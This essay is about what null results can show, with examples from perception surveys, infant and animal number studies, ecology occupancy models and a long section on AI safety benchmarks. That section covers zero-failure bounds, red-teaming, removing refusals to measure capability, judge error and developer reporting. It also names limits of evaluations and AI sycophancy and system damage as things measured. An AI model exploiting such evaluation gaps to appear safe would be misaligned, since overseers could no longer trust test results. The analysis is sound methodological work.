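Most people think that differences eventually become too small for us to tell apart. In *A Shared Intuitive (Mis)understanding of Psychophysical Law*, Sanford and Halberda (2023) surveyed 37 psychology undergraduates and 100 online workers, and between 72.5% and 94.4% agreed with this, depending on the question.

In the survey's most extreme case, a fairground game, a blindfolded player holds two bags with 3,000 grains of sand each, someone adds one grain to one bag, and the player has to say which is heavier. Every undergraduate who read this version said they would be completely guessing, as did 97.9% of the online workers. On average, people thought they would need more than 400 extra grains to feel any difference, even after Sanford and Halberda removed answers above 1,000. When asked about a player who got the single-grain game right several times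 in a row, nearly nine in ten attributed this to luck or cheating.

The signal detection model predicts an accuracy of 50.08% in this game. Sanford and Halberda estimate that telling this from chance would take on the order of 100,000 trials, but that looks much too low. The formula above gives about 2.4 million, and a test with 100,000 trials would detect the advantage only about 13% of the time.

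So the respondents were wrong by less than a tenth of a percentage point, if they were wrong at all. The smallest difference in the dot experiment was 2%, while one grain in 3,000 is about 0.03%. Sanford and Halberda accept that some differences, such as the weight of a single hydrogen atom, can be too small to affect the nervous system, and they call the number of grains needed an open empirical question. Their survey also made people choose between "completely guessing" and having some sense of which bag was heavier, so someone who expected to be right 50.1% of the time could reasonably have chosen "completely guessing".

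They argue that people hold this belief because, in everyday life, we know how confident we are but not how accurate we are. Someone comparing two similar weights feels unsure, makes one guess, and rarely finds out whether it was right, so they wouldn't notice a 51% success rate. In some areas, experience does support a limit on what people can distinguish. For example, adults often perform at chance when tested on two foreign speech sounds that native speakers tell apart easily.

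The belief may also encourage people to give up, since there is little point in looking carefully if you are sure you can't tell the dots apart. The survey didn't test this, but a large majority of the online workers expected adults to perform at chance on all four hard ratios in the dot experiment.

### Infants and the 2:1 limit

Researchers have reported similar limits for infants. Xu and Spelke (2000), in *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, showed babies pictures with the same number of dots until the babies got bored and their looking times halved. They then showed the babies six test pictures that alternated between the old number and a new one. Longer looks at the new number suggest a baby noticed the change.

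When the choice was between 8 and 16 dots, 12 of 16 babies looked longer at the new number, for an average of 6.2 seconds compared with 4.7 for the old one. With 8 and 12 dots, another 16 babies looked about equally long at both. Xu and Spelke concluded that infants can tell large numbers apart only when the ratio between them is large, and later papers often cite a limit of 2:1.

Sixteen babies are too few to establish a limit. The result for 8 against 16 only just reached significance, so even if the true effect was as large as the measured one, a repeat of the experiment would fail to reach significance about half the time. Any effect at 8 against 12 should be smaller. If 60% of all babies would look longer at the new number, a count of 16 babies would detect this only 17% of the time, and reliable detection would take about 150 babies. Looking times contain more information than a count,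 but not enough to make up the difference. Xu and Spelke themselves pointed out that other researchers' negative findings did not show that infants were incapable of representing number.

Later work suggests that 6-month-olds can distinguish quantities in a 2:3 ratio under better conditions. Wang and Feigenson (2020), in *Dynamic changes in numerical acuity in 4-month-old infants*, cite a 2008 study in which babies that age succeeded when each item they saw came with a sound. Wang and Feigenson then tried this with 128 younger babies, in four groups of 32.

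| Faces shown | Sound | Babies who looked longer at the new number | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 24 | No | 23 of 32 | 0.56 |
| 6 and 18 | No | 18 of 32 | 0.14 |
| 6 and 18 | Yes | 27 of 32 | 0.74 |
| 6 and 12 | Yes | 12 of 32 | 0.01 |

The effect size, d, is the average difference in looking time divided by its standard deviation across babies. Wang and Feigenson explain how they chose the number of babies, which is unusual for this kind of research. Thirty-two babies gave them 80% power to detect a medium effect (d of about 0.5), so they were likely to miss an effect of 0.14, which would have required about 400 babies to detect. Changing the trial to include sound made the effect large enough that fewer than 20 babies would have been sufficient.

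The babies may have done better with sound because the faces appeared one at a time, not because of the sound itself. In the silent version all the faces appeared at once, and no silent version showed them one by one. Either way, a careless reader of the silent test alone would have concluded that 4-month-olds can't tell 6 from 18. A baby may also notice the change but not find it interesting.

Infants can still differ from adults and improve with age. Wang and Feigenson found that 4-month-olds needed a ratio of 1:4 in silence, while 6-month-olds have succeeded at 1:2 in the same kind of test. Sanford and Halberda would describe this as a difference in slope, with younger babies' accuracy falling faster as the numbers get closer. That can be true even if neither group's accuracy ever falls to chance. Sami Yousif, a psychologist not involved in the dot experiment, told Scientific American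 that it exposes assumptions that have "plagued this literature for a while".

One good candidate for a real limit comes from infants. *Crossing the Boundary* describes experiments in which babies of 10 to 12 months crawl to one of two containers after watching someone put crackers in each. They reliably choose two or three crackers over one, but choose at random between one and four. A smooth decline can't explain this, because one against four is an easier ratio than one against two or three. The usual explanation is that infants keep track of small numbers of objects individually, and that this system fails completely once there are more than about three. The limit doesn't seem to extend to everything infants remember, since *Crossing the Boundary* found no such limit for linguistic sequences.

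### From "not significant" to "unable"

Animal studies tend to have even fewer subjects. In *Large Number Discrimination by Mosquitofish*, six fish learned to choose between groups of shapes and were then tested on new pairs. They succeeded at 7 against 14 and at 8 against 12, but not at 9 against 12. With six fish, the result for 8 against 12 was only just significant (p = .042), so a slightly smaller effect at 9 against 12 would probably not have reached significance.

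*Ontogeny of Numerical Abilities in Fish* gave newborn guppies a choice between two shoals, testing about 20 fish on each pair of numbers. The guppies preferred the larger shoal up to 3 against 4 but showed no significant preference at 4 against 5 or 5 against 6, and the paper concluded that they lack the capacity to tell these numbers apart at birth. According to *Zebrafish excel in number discrimination under an operant conditioning paradigm*, two other studies found that guppies can tell 4 from 5. Those fish may have been older or better trained, so the findings are compatible, but they show how much a reported limit can depend on the method.

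The review *The Sense of Number in Fish* notes that fish usually get fewer than 100 training trials, while primates and parrots often get thousands. Goldfish that had about 1,200 trials reached more than 90% correct. A ranking of species by the closest numbers they can tell apart may therefore partly reflect how much training researchers gave each species.

Testing each pair separately can also show animals failing easier pairs while passing harder ones. In *Wolves and Dogs May Rely on Non-numerical Cues in Quantity Discrimination Tasks*, wolves chose correctly on 64% of unrewarded test trials and passed most pairs up to a ratio of 0.80. They failed 2:3, 5:7 and 6:8, which should all be easier than 4:5. Overall, accuracy fell as the ratios approached 1, so the three failures are probably noise. A researcher who had tested only 2:3 might have reported a limit there.

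The wording of the papers makes these results look firmer than they are. Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*, examined 283 recent articles on animal cognition, behaviour and welfare that reported a non-significant result. Of the 44 titles that mentioned such a result, 37 presented it as the absence of an effect. In abstracts, 63% of the statements of results did the same, and only 26% correctly said that there was no significant difference. Even when the results section had the correct wording, the abstract said "no effect" more than half the time. Fewer than 5% of the articles discussed the size of the effect.

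Farrar and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly shorthand, since some scientists use "no difference" to mean "no significant difference". But they also found signs that many of the effects were real. If there had been no effect in any of the studies, the p-values should have been spread evenly. Instead, too many were low, as you would expect if small studies were missing real effects.

They recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers decide in advance the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether the data rule out effects that large or larger. *Numerical Abstraction in Young Domestic Chicks (Gallus gallus)* has almost enough information for one. Forty chicks chose between pictures of 6 and 9 elements, and their average score was 0.486, where 0.5 is chance. The paper describes them as "unable to discriminate" the two. The standard error of 0.022 gives a 95% confidence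 interval from about 0.44 to 0.53, so the experiment makes a strong preference for the right picture unlikely, but it could not have detected an advantage as small as the one people have at 50 dots against 51.

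## Safety benchmarks with no harmful outputs: how many trials bound a rate

The chick experiment could rule out a strong preference but not a weak one. The same reasoning is much simpler when the chance level is close to zero and the tested behavior never occurs, as when a model passes a safety benchmark perfectly. The tester sends the model a fixed set of prompts asking for something harmful, such as instructions for a bomb, and counts the harmful answers. If there are none, how high could the model's rate of harmful answers still be?

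### The rule of three

Suppose each prompt produces a harmful answer with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of a clean result, meaning no harmful answers in n trials, is (1 − p)^n. This shrinks as p grows, so at some value of p a clean result becomes too unlikely to believe. With the usual cutoff of 5%,

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n trials produce no harmful outputs, the 95% upper limit on the harmful-output rate is the value of p that satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Any higher rate would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is easy to calculate mentally. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. For 20 trials it gives 15%, compared with an exact limit of 14%, and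 the approximation improves with more trials.

| To bound the rate below | Clean trials needed, 95% confidence | Clean trials needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Lowering the limit to a tenth takes about ten times as many trials, whereas detecting an advantage a tenth as large in the dot experiment takes a hundred times as many. The table assumes that the model gives no harmful answers, but a model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, gives at least one in 78% of 299-prompt tests. Testers who want to allow for one harmful answer need 473 trials to bound the rate below 1%.

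Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No patient in these series had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit on the rate of such an injury ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series. The higher limits came from the smaller series and didn't mean that those surgeons were more dangerous.

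An upper limit on a rate is a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the limit as an estimate in later calculations, to be conservative, may backfire. The limit also applies to the rate, not to the number of events in a future sample. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, point out that people have wrongly treated three as a reasonable maximum for that number. If the true rate were 3/n, another n trials would produce four or more events about 35% of the time.

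### Eight test suites

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied this arithmetic to eight suites that developers and researchers use to test language models. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520 prompts, so a result with no harmful answers bounds the rate of such answers at 0.57%. The same result on the largest suite, which has 2,100 prompts, would bound it at 0.14%.

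The next table shows how often a model with a given rate of harmful answers would give none on test suites of different sizes. The 313-prompt suite is StrongREJECT. The last column is for comparison, since none of the eight suites is that large.

| True rate | 313 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 73% | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% |
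| 0.01% | 97% | 95% | 81% | 37% |

Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to bound a rate below 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. Kaur concludes that the suites are large enough for common kinds of harm and far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. This seems right about size, but Kaur took only the sizes from the suites and assumed the harm rates. Two of the suites also don't measure harmful answers. XSTest uses 250 safe prompts to check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench's 2,100 questions are multiple choice.

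Comparing two models takes more trials than bounding the rate of one. If a new model halves the rate from 1% to 0.5%, a test with AdvBench would detect the improvement only about 23% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 3,700 prompts for each model.

### What a clean result is worth as evidence

According to Kaur, the improvement that safety reports most often claim is a 50% reduction in harm. To find out how strongly a clean result supports such a claim, one can compare its probability at a rate of p/2 with its probability at a rate of p. The likelihood ratio in favour of the lower rate is

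[(1 − p/2)/(1 − p)]^n ≈ e^(np/2)

Here np is the number of harmful answers expected at the higher rate. If five are expected, seeing none is strong evidence against that rate. If only 0.05 are expected, a clean result is nearly certain at either rate, and the ratio is close to 1. For a test of fixed length, a clean result is therefore weaker evidence when the harm is rarer.

The same comparison works for a test with exactly one harmful answer. That answer is twice as likely at the higher rate, while each of the n − 1 harmless answers is still more likely at the lower rate.

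| Rates compared | No harmful answers in 520 | One harmful answer in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower | 6.8 to 1 for the lower |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower | 1.8 to 1 for the lower |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower | 1.5 to 1 for the higher |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower | 1.9 to 1 for the higher |

Kaur shows that finding no harmful answers in n prompts is stronger evidence than finding one when the higher rate is above about 0.7/n (0.13% for 520 prompts), and weaker evidence when it is below that.

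In the top two rows, both results favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate should have given about five harmful answers and one with a 0.5% rate between two and three. The clean test is therefore not cancelling out a failure in those rows. The two results favour different rates, with the clean one providing stronger evidence, only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

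The ratio needed depends on how bad each mistake would be and on what the decision-maker believed beforehand. Kaur's example is a regulator who starts with even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay. This regulator needs a ratio of 100 to 1, which takes 915 clean trials when comparing rates of 1% and 0.5%, and 9,204 when comparing 0.1% and 0.05%. For 0.001% and 0.0005%, even 100,000 clean trials, which Kaur takes as the most anyone could afford, give a ratio of only about 1.6 to 1. To learn about rates that low, testers have to extrapolate from more common outputs or use other kinds of evidence.

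### A better test instead of a longer one

Testers can also try to make each trial more informative by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour and adapt to the model's answers. Let q₁ be the probability that such an attempt succeeds against a dangerous model, and q₀ the probability against an acceptable one. Each failed attempt then favours the acceptable model by a factor of (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁).

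Kaur uses made-up numbers to show how much this matters. If a red team breaks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign favours the acceptable model by 9 to 1. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to match that if the dangerous model gives harmful outputs 0.1% of the time and the acceptable one 0.05%. If the red team instead breaks 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns give only 7.6 to 1, because the team breaks almost everything and its failures are mostly bad luck. Both teams have the same success rate against dangerous models, so that rate alone doesn't determine how strongly a failed campaign favours the acceptable model.

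A campaign counts as one trial even if it involves a hundred prompts, because the attacker chooses each prompt after seeing the answers to earlier ones. To estimate q₁, testers have to run the same procedure on a model they know is dangerous. Kaur reports that companies routinely build such models but almost never publish the result. Estimating q₀ is harder, because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

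### From harmful outputs to abilities

These are all rates of harmful output, and a model may be able to do something that it rarely does. Suppose a model agrees to a harmful request with probability a, and its answer then works with probability b. The rate of harmful answers is a × b, and a test with no harmful answers limits only this product. A model that could give perfect instructions for a weapon but refuses 99.9% of requests would complete AdvBench without a harmful answer 59% of the time. If the scorer counts only working instructions, a model that always agrees but always gets the instructions wrong would never produce a harmful answer. To estimate b, a tester has to remove the refusals first.

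Once the model no longer refuses, the zero-event bound also applies to abilities. If a model fails 299 independent attempts at a task, its success probability under those conditions is below 1% with 95% confidence. On an open-ended task, where lucky guesses are rare, the strength of a single success as evidence of ability depends mainly on the scoring. If the scorer would wrongly credit a failing model 1% of the time, a recorded success is at most 100 times as likely from a model that has the ability as from one that lacks it.

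Kaur argues that a test with no harmful outputs, however many trials it includes, is almost no evidence about whether any procedure could make the model produce one. That is true if the success probability could be as low as you like. But 149 failures favour absence over a specific alternative, such as a 2% success rate, by 20 to 1. Better elicitation, like a better red team, reduces the number of trials needed by raising the success rate of a model that has the capability. If better tools would raise that rate from 2% to 20%, 14 failures with the tools would be about as informative as 149 without them.

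The upper limit on the rate applies to a single attempt, but attackers can make many. If the true rate equals the upper limit from n clean trials, another n attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. To show that an attacker's chance of ever succeeding is below 5%, a tester needs about 58 clean trials for every attempt the attacker can make, or about 58,000 if the attacker can make 1,000 attempts.

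For tasks with several steps, the risk also depends on how much progress an attacker loses after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a four-step task on which an AI agent has failed ten trials at each step. Under their assumptions, these results imply that the agent's chance of finishing the task stays below 1% for 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the start, but for only 10 attempts if it keeps its progress.

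### What breaks the arithmetic

The bound assumes independent trials, and repeated runs of one prompt usually aren't. Take 100 prompts with ten runs each and no harmful answers. If all 1,000 trials are independent, the upper limit is 0.3%. If each prompt either always works or never does, the repeats add nothing and the limit is 3%. Statisticians describe the cases in between with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if runs of the same prompt are independent and 1 if they always agree. With m runs per prompt, n trials are worth roughly

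n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However many times the tester repeats a prompt, it is never worth more than 1/ρ trials.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was only 0.171, but this was enough to make the 8,830 responses equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found much higher correlations when language models judged the same item ten times, which made the ten judgements equivalent to between one and two independent ones.

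Results from different prompts can be correlated too, since authors often write many prompts from one template. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, a suite is equivalent to independent trials numbering 29% of its nominal size. AdvBench would then be equivalent to about 150 trials, and a clean result would bound the rate at roughly 2%. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends a model that includes the correlation directly. But testers can't estimate the correlation from a clean result, because there are no harmful answers to check for clustering. Without an estimate from another source, the cautious choice is to count each prompt once, or each template once if the prompts are close copies.

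Repeats are still useful for finding out whether a particular prompt ever works. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from one small model disagreed with the majority of 20 answers on about 7.5% of prompts. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gave four models the same 90 prompts, three times each and then 100 times each. For every model, fewer prompts stayed free of failures in the longer test. Any model that fails occasionally would show this pattern, so the short test may still have estimated the average failure rate correctly, but three clean answers are weak evidence that a prompt is harmless. Similarly, 100 attempts at one hacking puzzle are a good test of whether a model can solve that puzzle, but a poor test of whether it can solve similar ones.

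Deciding when to stop based on the results also invalidates the bound. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without one. If the tester repeats the 299-prompt test until the model passes and reports only that test, the model has a 40% chance of passing within ten tests. A tester who keeps sampling until there are 299 harmless answers in a row will get them from this model after about 1,900 trials on average.

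For tests without a fixed length, Chang (2026), in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, recommends confidence sequences, which are wider intervals that remain valid whenever the tester stops. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) favours Bayesian methods, which combine the results with a prior, because their conclusions don't depend on the stopping rule. These methods require that the model's behaviour stays the same during the test and that the tester doesn't choose later questions based on earlier answers. They also don't correct for failed tests that the tester leaves out.

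Most benchmarks use another language model to judge the answers, and its errors also affect the limit. If the judge flags a share t of harmful answers and a share f of harmless ones, the rate of flagged answers is f + (t − f)p, where p is the true rate of harmful answers (*Noisy but Valid*, 2026). With no false alarms, the upper limit for p is the ordinary limit divided by t, so a judge that misses half of the harmful answers doubles the limit. Missed correct answers raise the limit on an ability in the same way. The automatic scoring in Cacioli's experiment missed 30% of correct answers, which would raise a 1% limit on success to 1.4%.

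False alarms make a result of zero harmful outputs rare, even for a safe model. A judge that flags 1% of harmless answers would flag at least one answer from a perfectly safe model in 99.5% of tests with 520 prompts. The definition of a failure can matter as much as the judge's accuracy. When Broadwater counted only harmful answers, Gemma 3N failed about four times as often as GPT-OSS-20B. Including other answers that should have been refusals raised the ratio to eleven, and adding gibberish lowered it to two and a half.

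A test with no harmful outputs limits the rate only for prompts like the ones in the test. The prompts the model receives in use may differ, and this is the hardest problem to fix with statistics. If a model gives harmful answers only in Swahili and the test is in English, the result puts no limit on the rate in use.

Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 messages from real users. Prompts within the suites had a text similarity score of about 0.18 with each other and less than 0.06 with the real messages. Prompts written to provoke harm should look different from ordinary conversation, so this gap doesn't show that the suites are bad. The relevant comparison is with real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

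*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that changing the type of risk named in red-teaming instructions affected the harms elicited about as much as changing the model did. A red team whose instructions never mention biological weapons therefore provides little evidence about a model's biological weapons risks, however many attempts it makes.

### How developers report zeros

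A reader can calculate an upper limit on the rate only if the developer publishes the number of trials. Singh (2026) looked at one safety claim from each of eight developers, in documents from January 2025 to August 2026, in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*. Three developers gave a count and explained what they had counted. All three counts come from tests of ability that are much smaller than the benchmarks for harmful answers.

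| Model | Reported result | 95% upper limit, if trials are independent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 0 of 10 attempts at one biology software task | 26% of attempts at that task |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 reverse-engineering challenges, up to 30 tries each | 53% of similar challenges |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 hacking challenges, 5 to 30 tries each | 21% of similar challenges |

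The last two limits also assume that the developers picked their challenges at random from some larger set, which is doubtful. For a single challenge, 30 failed tries bound the success rate at 9.5% per try, and five bound it only at 45%.

The claims from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft did not include the number of trials. Microsoft reported a 0% failure rate on self-harm prompts for its Phi-4-Mini model. Without the number of trials or a rounding rule, that could mean no failures in 20 trials or two in 1,000. Singh found no suitable document among 50 news posts from Mistral, the eighth developer.

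Singh's audit doesn't show how common missing denominators are, because Singh chose the earliest document from each developer that fitted the criteria, preferring those with a count and a result at or near zero. A developer may also have reported the number of trials elsewhere. Still, Kaur found something similar in a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models. Only one result included exact counts of both harmful answers and trials, and none of the documents reported how correlated the trials were.

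Reporting a zero result properly takes very little space. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), which tested whether AI agents damage the systems they work on, lists tasks with no damage in eight runs as "no damage observed" and gives an interval for the damage rate that goes up to 36.9%.

An exact count can still leave the rate of harmful responses unclear if it is a count of prompts. In its 2023 report on Claude 2, Anthropic stated that the model had given a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the share of harmful responses could have been anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

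## Species surveys: how many visits before a species is called absent

The zero-event bound puts an upper limit on a success rate, but decision-makers often want the probability that the ability is missing altogether. Ecologists regularly need this kind of number. If surveyors find no protected snakes in a meadow, a builder would like to conclude that there are none, but the snakes may have been hidden under a rock. Since the early 2000s, many ecologists have dealt with this by separately estimating how often a species is present at a site and how often a visit finds it where it is present.

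### Thirty-four visits for one snake

Kéry (2002), in *Inferring the absence of a species*, calculated how many times surveyors must visit a site without finding asp vipers, smooth snakes or grass snakes before assuming that the species is absent. The data came from 645 visits to 87 European sites between 1994 and 1998. Kéry estimated how often surveyors found each species per visit at sites where it was known to live. That rate depended heavily on population size.

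| Species | Visits that find it, small population | Visits that find it, large population | Fruitless visits needed, small population | Fruitless visits needed, large population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asp viper | 23% | 70% | 12 | 3 |
| Smooth snake | 9% | 56% | 34 | 4 |
| Grass snake | 11% | 25% | 26 | 11 |

The last column applies Kéry's rule to the large populations. Kéry recommends using the numbers for small populations, because a site where nobody has seen a snake may well have only a few. The rule is the zero-event equation solved for the number of trials. If each visit has a 23% chance of finding vipers, the probability that 12 visits all miss them is 0.77^12, or about 4%. For 11 visits, it is slightly more than 5%.

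Sites in the study averaged only seven or eight visits in five years. Seven visits would miss a small population of smooth snakes about half the time, so Kéry suspects that some species are more widespread than people think.

### From missed visits to a probability of absence

Kéry describes a site as unoccupied "with 95% probability" after enough visits without finding snakes. Strictly, the remaining 5% is the chance that every visit would miss the snakes if they were there. This differs from the chance that snakes are there when every visit has missed them, which also depends on how likely they were to be there before the survey. Wintle, Walshe and colleagues, in *Designing occupancy surveys and interpreting non-detection when observations are imperfect*, call confusing the two the "inverse fallacy" and find it in several published surveys.

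Let ψ be the probability that the species is present before anyone visits, and p the probability that one visit finds it if it is. A site can produce K empty visits in two ways. Either the species is absent, which has probability 1 − ψ, or it is present and every visit misses it, which has probability ψ(1 − p)^K. Adding these gives

P(K empty visits) = (1 − ψ) + ψ(1 − p)^K

The probability that the species is present after K misses is the second way's share of the total:

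P(present after K misses) = ψ(1 − p)^K / [(1 − ψ) + ψ(1 − p)^K]

If a species has a 50% chance of occupying a site (ψ = 0.5) and a 30% chance of being detected on each visit when present (p = 0.3), the chance of missing it on all eight visits (K = 8) when it is present is 0.7^8, or 0.058. After eight visits without a detection, the probability that the species is present is 0.058/1.058, or about 5%. Each visit without a detection multiplies the odds of presence by 1 − p.

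Twelve visits without finding a viper lower a 10% prior probability that vipers are present to 0.5%, a 50% prior to 4%, and a 90% prior to only 28%. A surveyor therefore needs more visits in good habitat than in bad to conclude that a species is absent. Wintle and colleagues calculated how many visits this takes for an Australian tree frog that prefers large streams with palms. On the largest such stream in their data, it would take about nine night searches without finding the frog to be 95% sure that it was absent. It would take about 18 with automatic sound recorders, which detect the frog less often.

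### Estimating both numbers from one survey

The formula needs values for ψ and p, and repeat visits can provide both. Suppose surveyors visit 100 ponds twice and hear toads at 24 of them on the first night. On the second night they hear toads at 12 of those 24 and at 12 new ponds. All of the first 24 ponds have toads, so a visit seems to detect them about half the time. Those 24 are therefore about half of the ponds with toads, so about 48 ponds have them. The surveyors have heard toads at 36 ponds, so about 12 of the 64 silent ponds should also have them.

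MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*, extended this reasoning to any number of visits. In their model, a pond where surveyors hear toads on only the second and fourth of five visits has probability ψ(1 − p)p(1 − p)p(1 − p). A pond where they hear no toads on any of the five visits has probability (1 − ψ) + ψ(1 − p)^5. Multiplying these probabilities across all the ponds gives the probability of the whole survey, and the estimates of ψ and p are the values that make it largest.

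The model assumes that no pond gains or loses its toads during the survey, that nobody mistakes another sound for a toad, and that the results at one pond don't affect those at another. It allows p to depend on things the surveyors measure, such as temperature.

MacKenzie and colleagues tried the model on data from volunteers who listened for three minutes after sundown at wetlands in Maryland. Over about nine visits per site, the volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 sites, or 34%. The researchers used the model to estimate that 49% of the sites had toads, which would mean the volunteers missed them at about four. This estimate is rough, with a standard error of 13 percentage points. For another frog, the spring peeper, the estimate was barely higher than the 83% of sites where volunteers had heard it.

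In simulations, the method worked reasonably well when p was at least 0.3 and each site had at least five visits. MacKenzie and colleagues advise caution when p is below 0.15 and there are fewer than seven visits, especially if the model estimates that nearly every site is occupied, because there is then too little information to tell empty sites from those where the species was missed.

### Easy sites and hard sites

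The basic model also assumes that a visit is equally likely to succeed at every occupied site, apart from measured differences. This assumption clearly fails for Kéry's snakes if nobody knows the population sizes. Suppose ψ is still 0.5, but p is 0.3 at only half of the occupied sites and 0.02 at the other half. The chance of missing the species on all eight visits to an occupied site is now the average of 0.7^8 and 0.98^8, or 0.45. The probability that the species is present after eight misses is 0.45/1.45, about 31%.

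| Fruitless visits | Probability of presence, all occupied sites with p = 0.3 | Probability of presence, half with p = 0.3 and half with p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 37% |
| 8 | 5% | 31% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 25% |
| 50 | under 0.1% | 15% |

Getting below 5% takes nine visits without a detection in the first case and 112 in the second. The first few visits rule out a population that is easy to detect. After that, another visit without a detection is nearly as likely at a site where the species is present but hard to detect as at a site where it is absent.

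Surveyors wouldn't know about this mixture beforehand, and the sites where they found the species wouldn't be representative. Eight visits would find it at 94% of the easy sites but only 15% of the hard ones, so easy sites would make up 86% of the successes. With enough data, fitting the basic occupancy model would give p = 0.27 and ψ = 0.30. The estimated chance of presence after eight misses would then be 3%, when the true figure is 31%. *On site occupancy models with heterogeneity* gives the general result that ignoring differences in detection leads to underestimates of presence.

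It would be hard to tell from the data that anything was wrong. In a survey of 200 sites, surveyors should find the species exactly once at about 17 sites and exactly twice at about 15. The basic model would predict 14 and 18, a difference small enough to be mistaken for chance.

### Same data, different conclusions

One remedy is a model that lets p vary between sites, but someone has to choose how it varies, and the data may not help with the choice. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed this for a related problem. Ecologists trap animals on several occasions and use the numbers caught once, twice and so on to estimate how many they never caught. Reasonable models of how animals differ in their chance of being caught can predict practically the same catches from populations of very different sizes.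 Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if different values of it would produce the same data.

Link later gave an example with four trapping occasions. In one population, three-quarters of the animals have a 25% chance of capture each time and the rest have a 75% chance. In the other, the chances follow a smooth curve (a beta distribution), and many animals have a chance close to zero. In both populations, the expected numbers of animals caught once, twice, three times and four times are in the ratio 28:18:12:7. If ecologists catch 1,000 different animals, the first model implies a population of about 1,310 and the second about 1,970. Trapping more animals over four occasions would not show which model is right.

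Ruling out animals that are almost impossible to catch does not solve the problem. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) describes two model populations in which every animal has at least a 5% chance of capture over six occasions. The expected catches are identical, but for every 100 animals caught, one model implies 22 missed animals and the other 15.

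Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, replied that the problem disappears if the analyst assumes a family of distributions. If the animals fall into m groups, for example, the data can determine the population size from at least 2m trapping occasions. Link agreed with the mathematics but found it "not very reassuring", because nothing in the data justifies choosing one family over another. Link's objection seems stronger for claims of absence, since the families differ mainly in how many nearly uncatchable animals they allow.

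Royle (2006), in *Site Occupancy Models with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, showed that the problem remains in occupancy surveys, even though surveyors can count the sites where they found nothing, while trappers can't count the animals they never caught. Royle started with a survey of five visits per site and looked for the closest match under five assumptions about how detection varies. The last column below follows from Royle's figures.

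| How detection varies between occupied sites | Sites with no detections | Sites with one detection | Sites occupied | Chance that a site with no detections is occupied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 63% | 21% | 51% | 22% |
| With the number of animals | 63% | 21% | 57% | 32% |
| Two kinds of site | 63% | 22% | 62% | 40% |
| Bell curve (on a log-odds scale) | 63% | 22% | 75% | 60% |
| Beta distribution | 63% | 22% | 91% | 86% |

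If the bell curve were true, a statistical test with 200 sites would reject the first model only 27% of the time. It would reject the beta distribution 5% of the time, no more often than it would reject a correct model. So one ecologist could estimate a 60% chance that an empty-looking site is occupied, another could estimate 86% from the same data, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

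This also happens with real birds. Surveyors visited 50 stops along a route 11 times in about a month and saw tree swallows at 58% of them. Three of Royle's models fitted the counts about equally well but estimated that swallows were present at 67%, 78% and 92% of the stops. For blue jays, detection didn't seem to vary between stops, and most of the models gave similar estimates.

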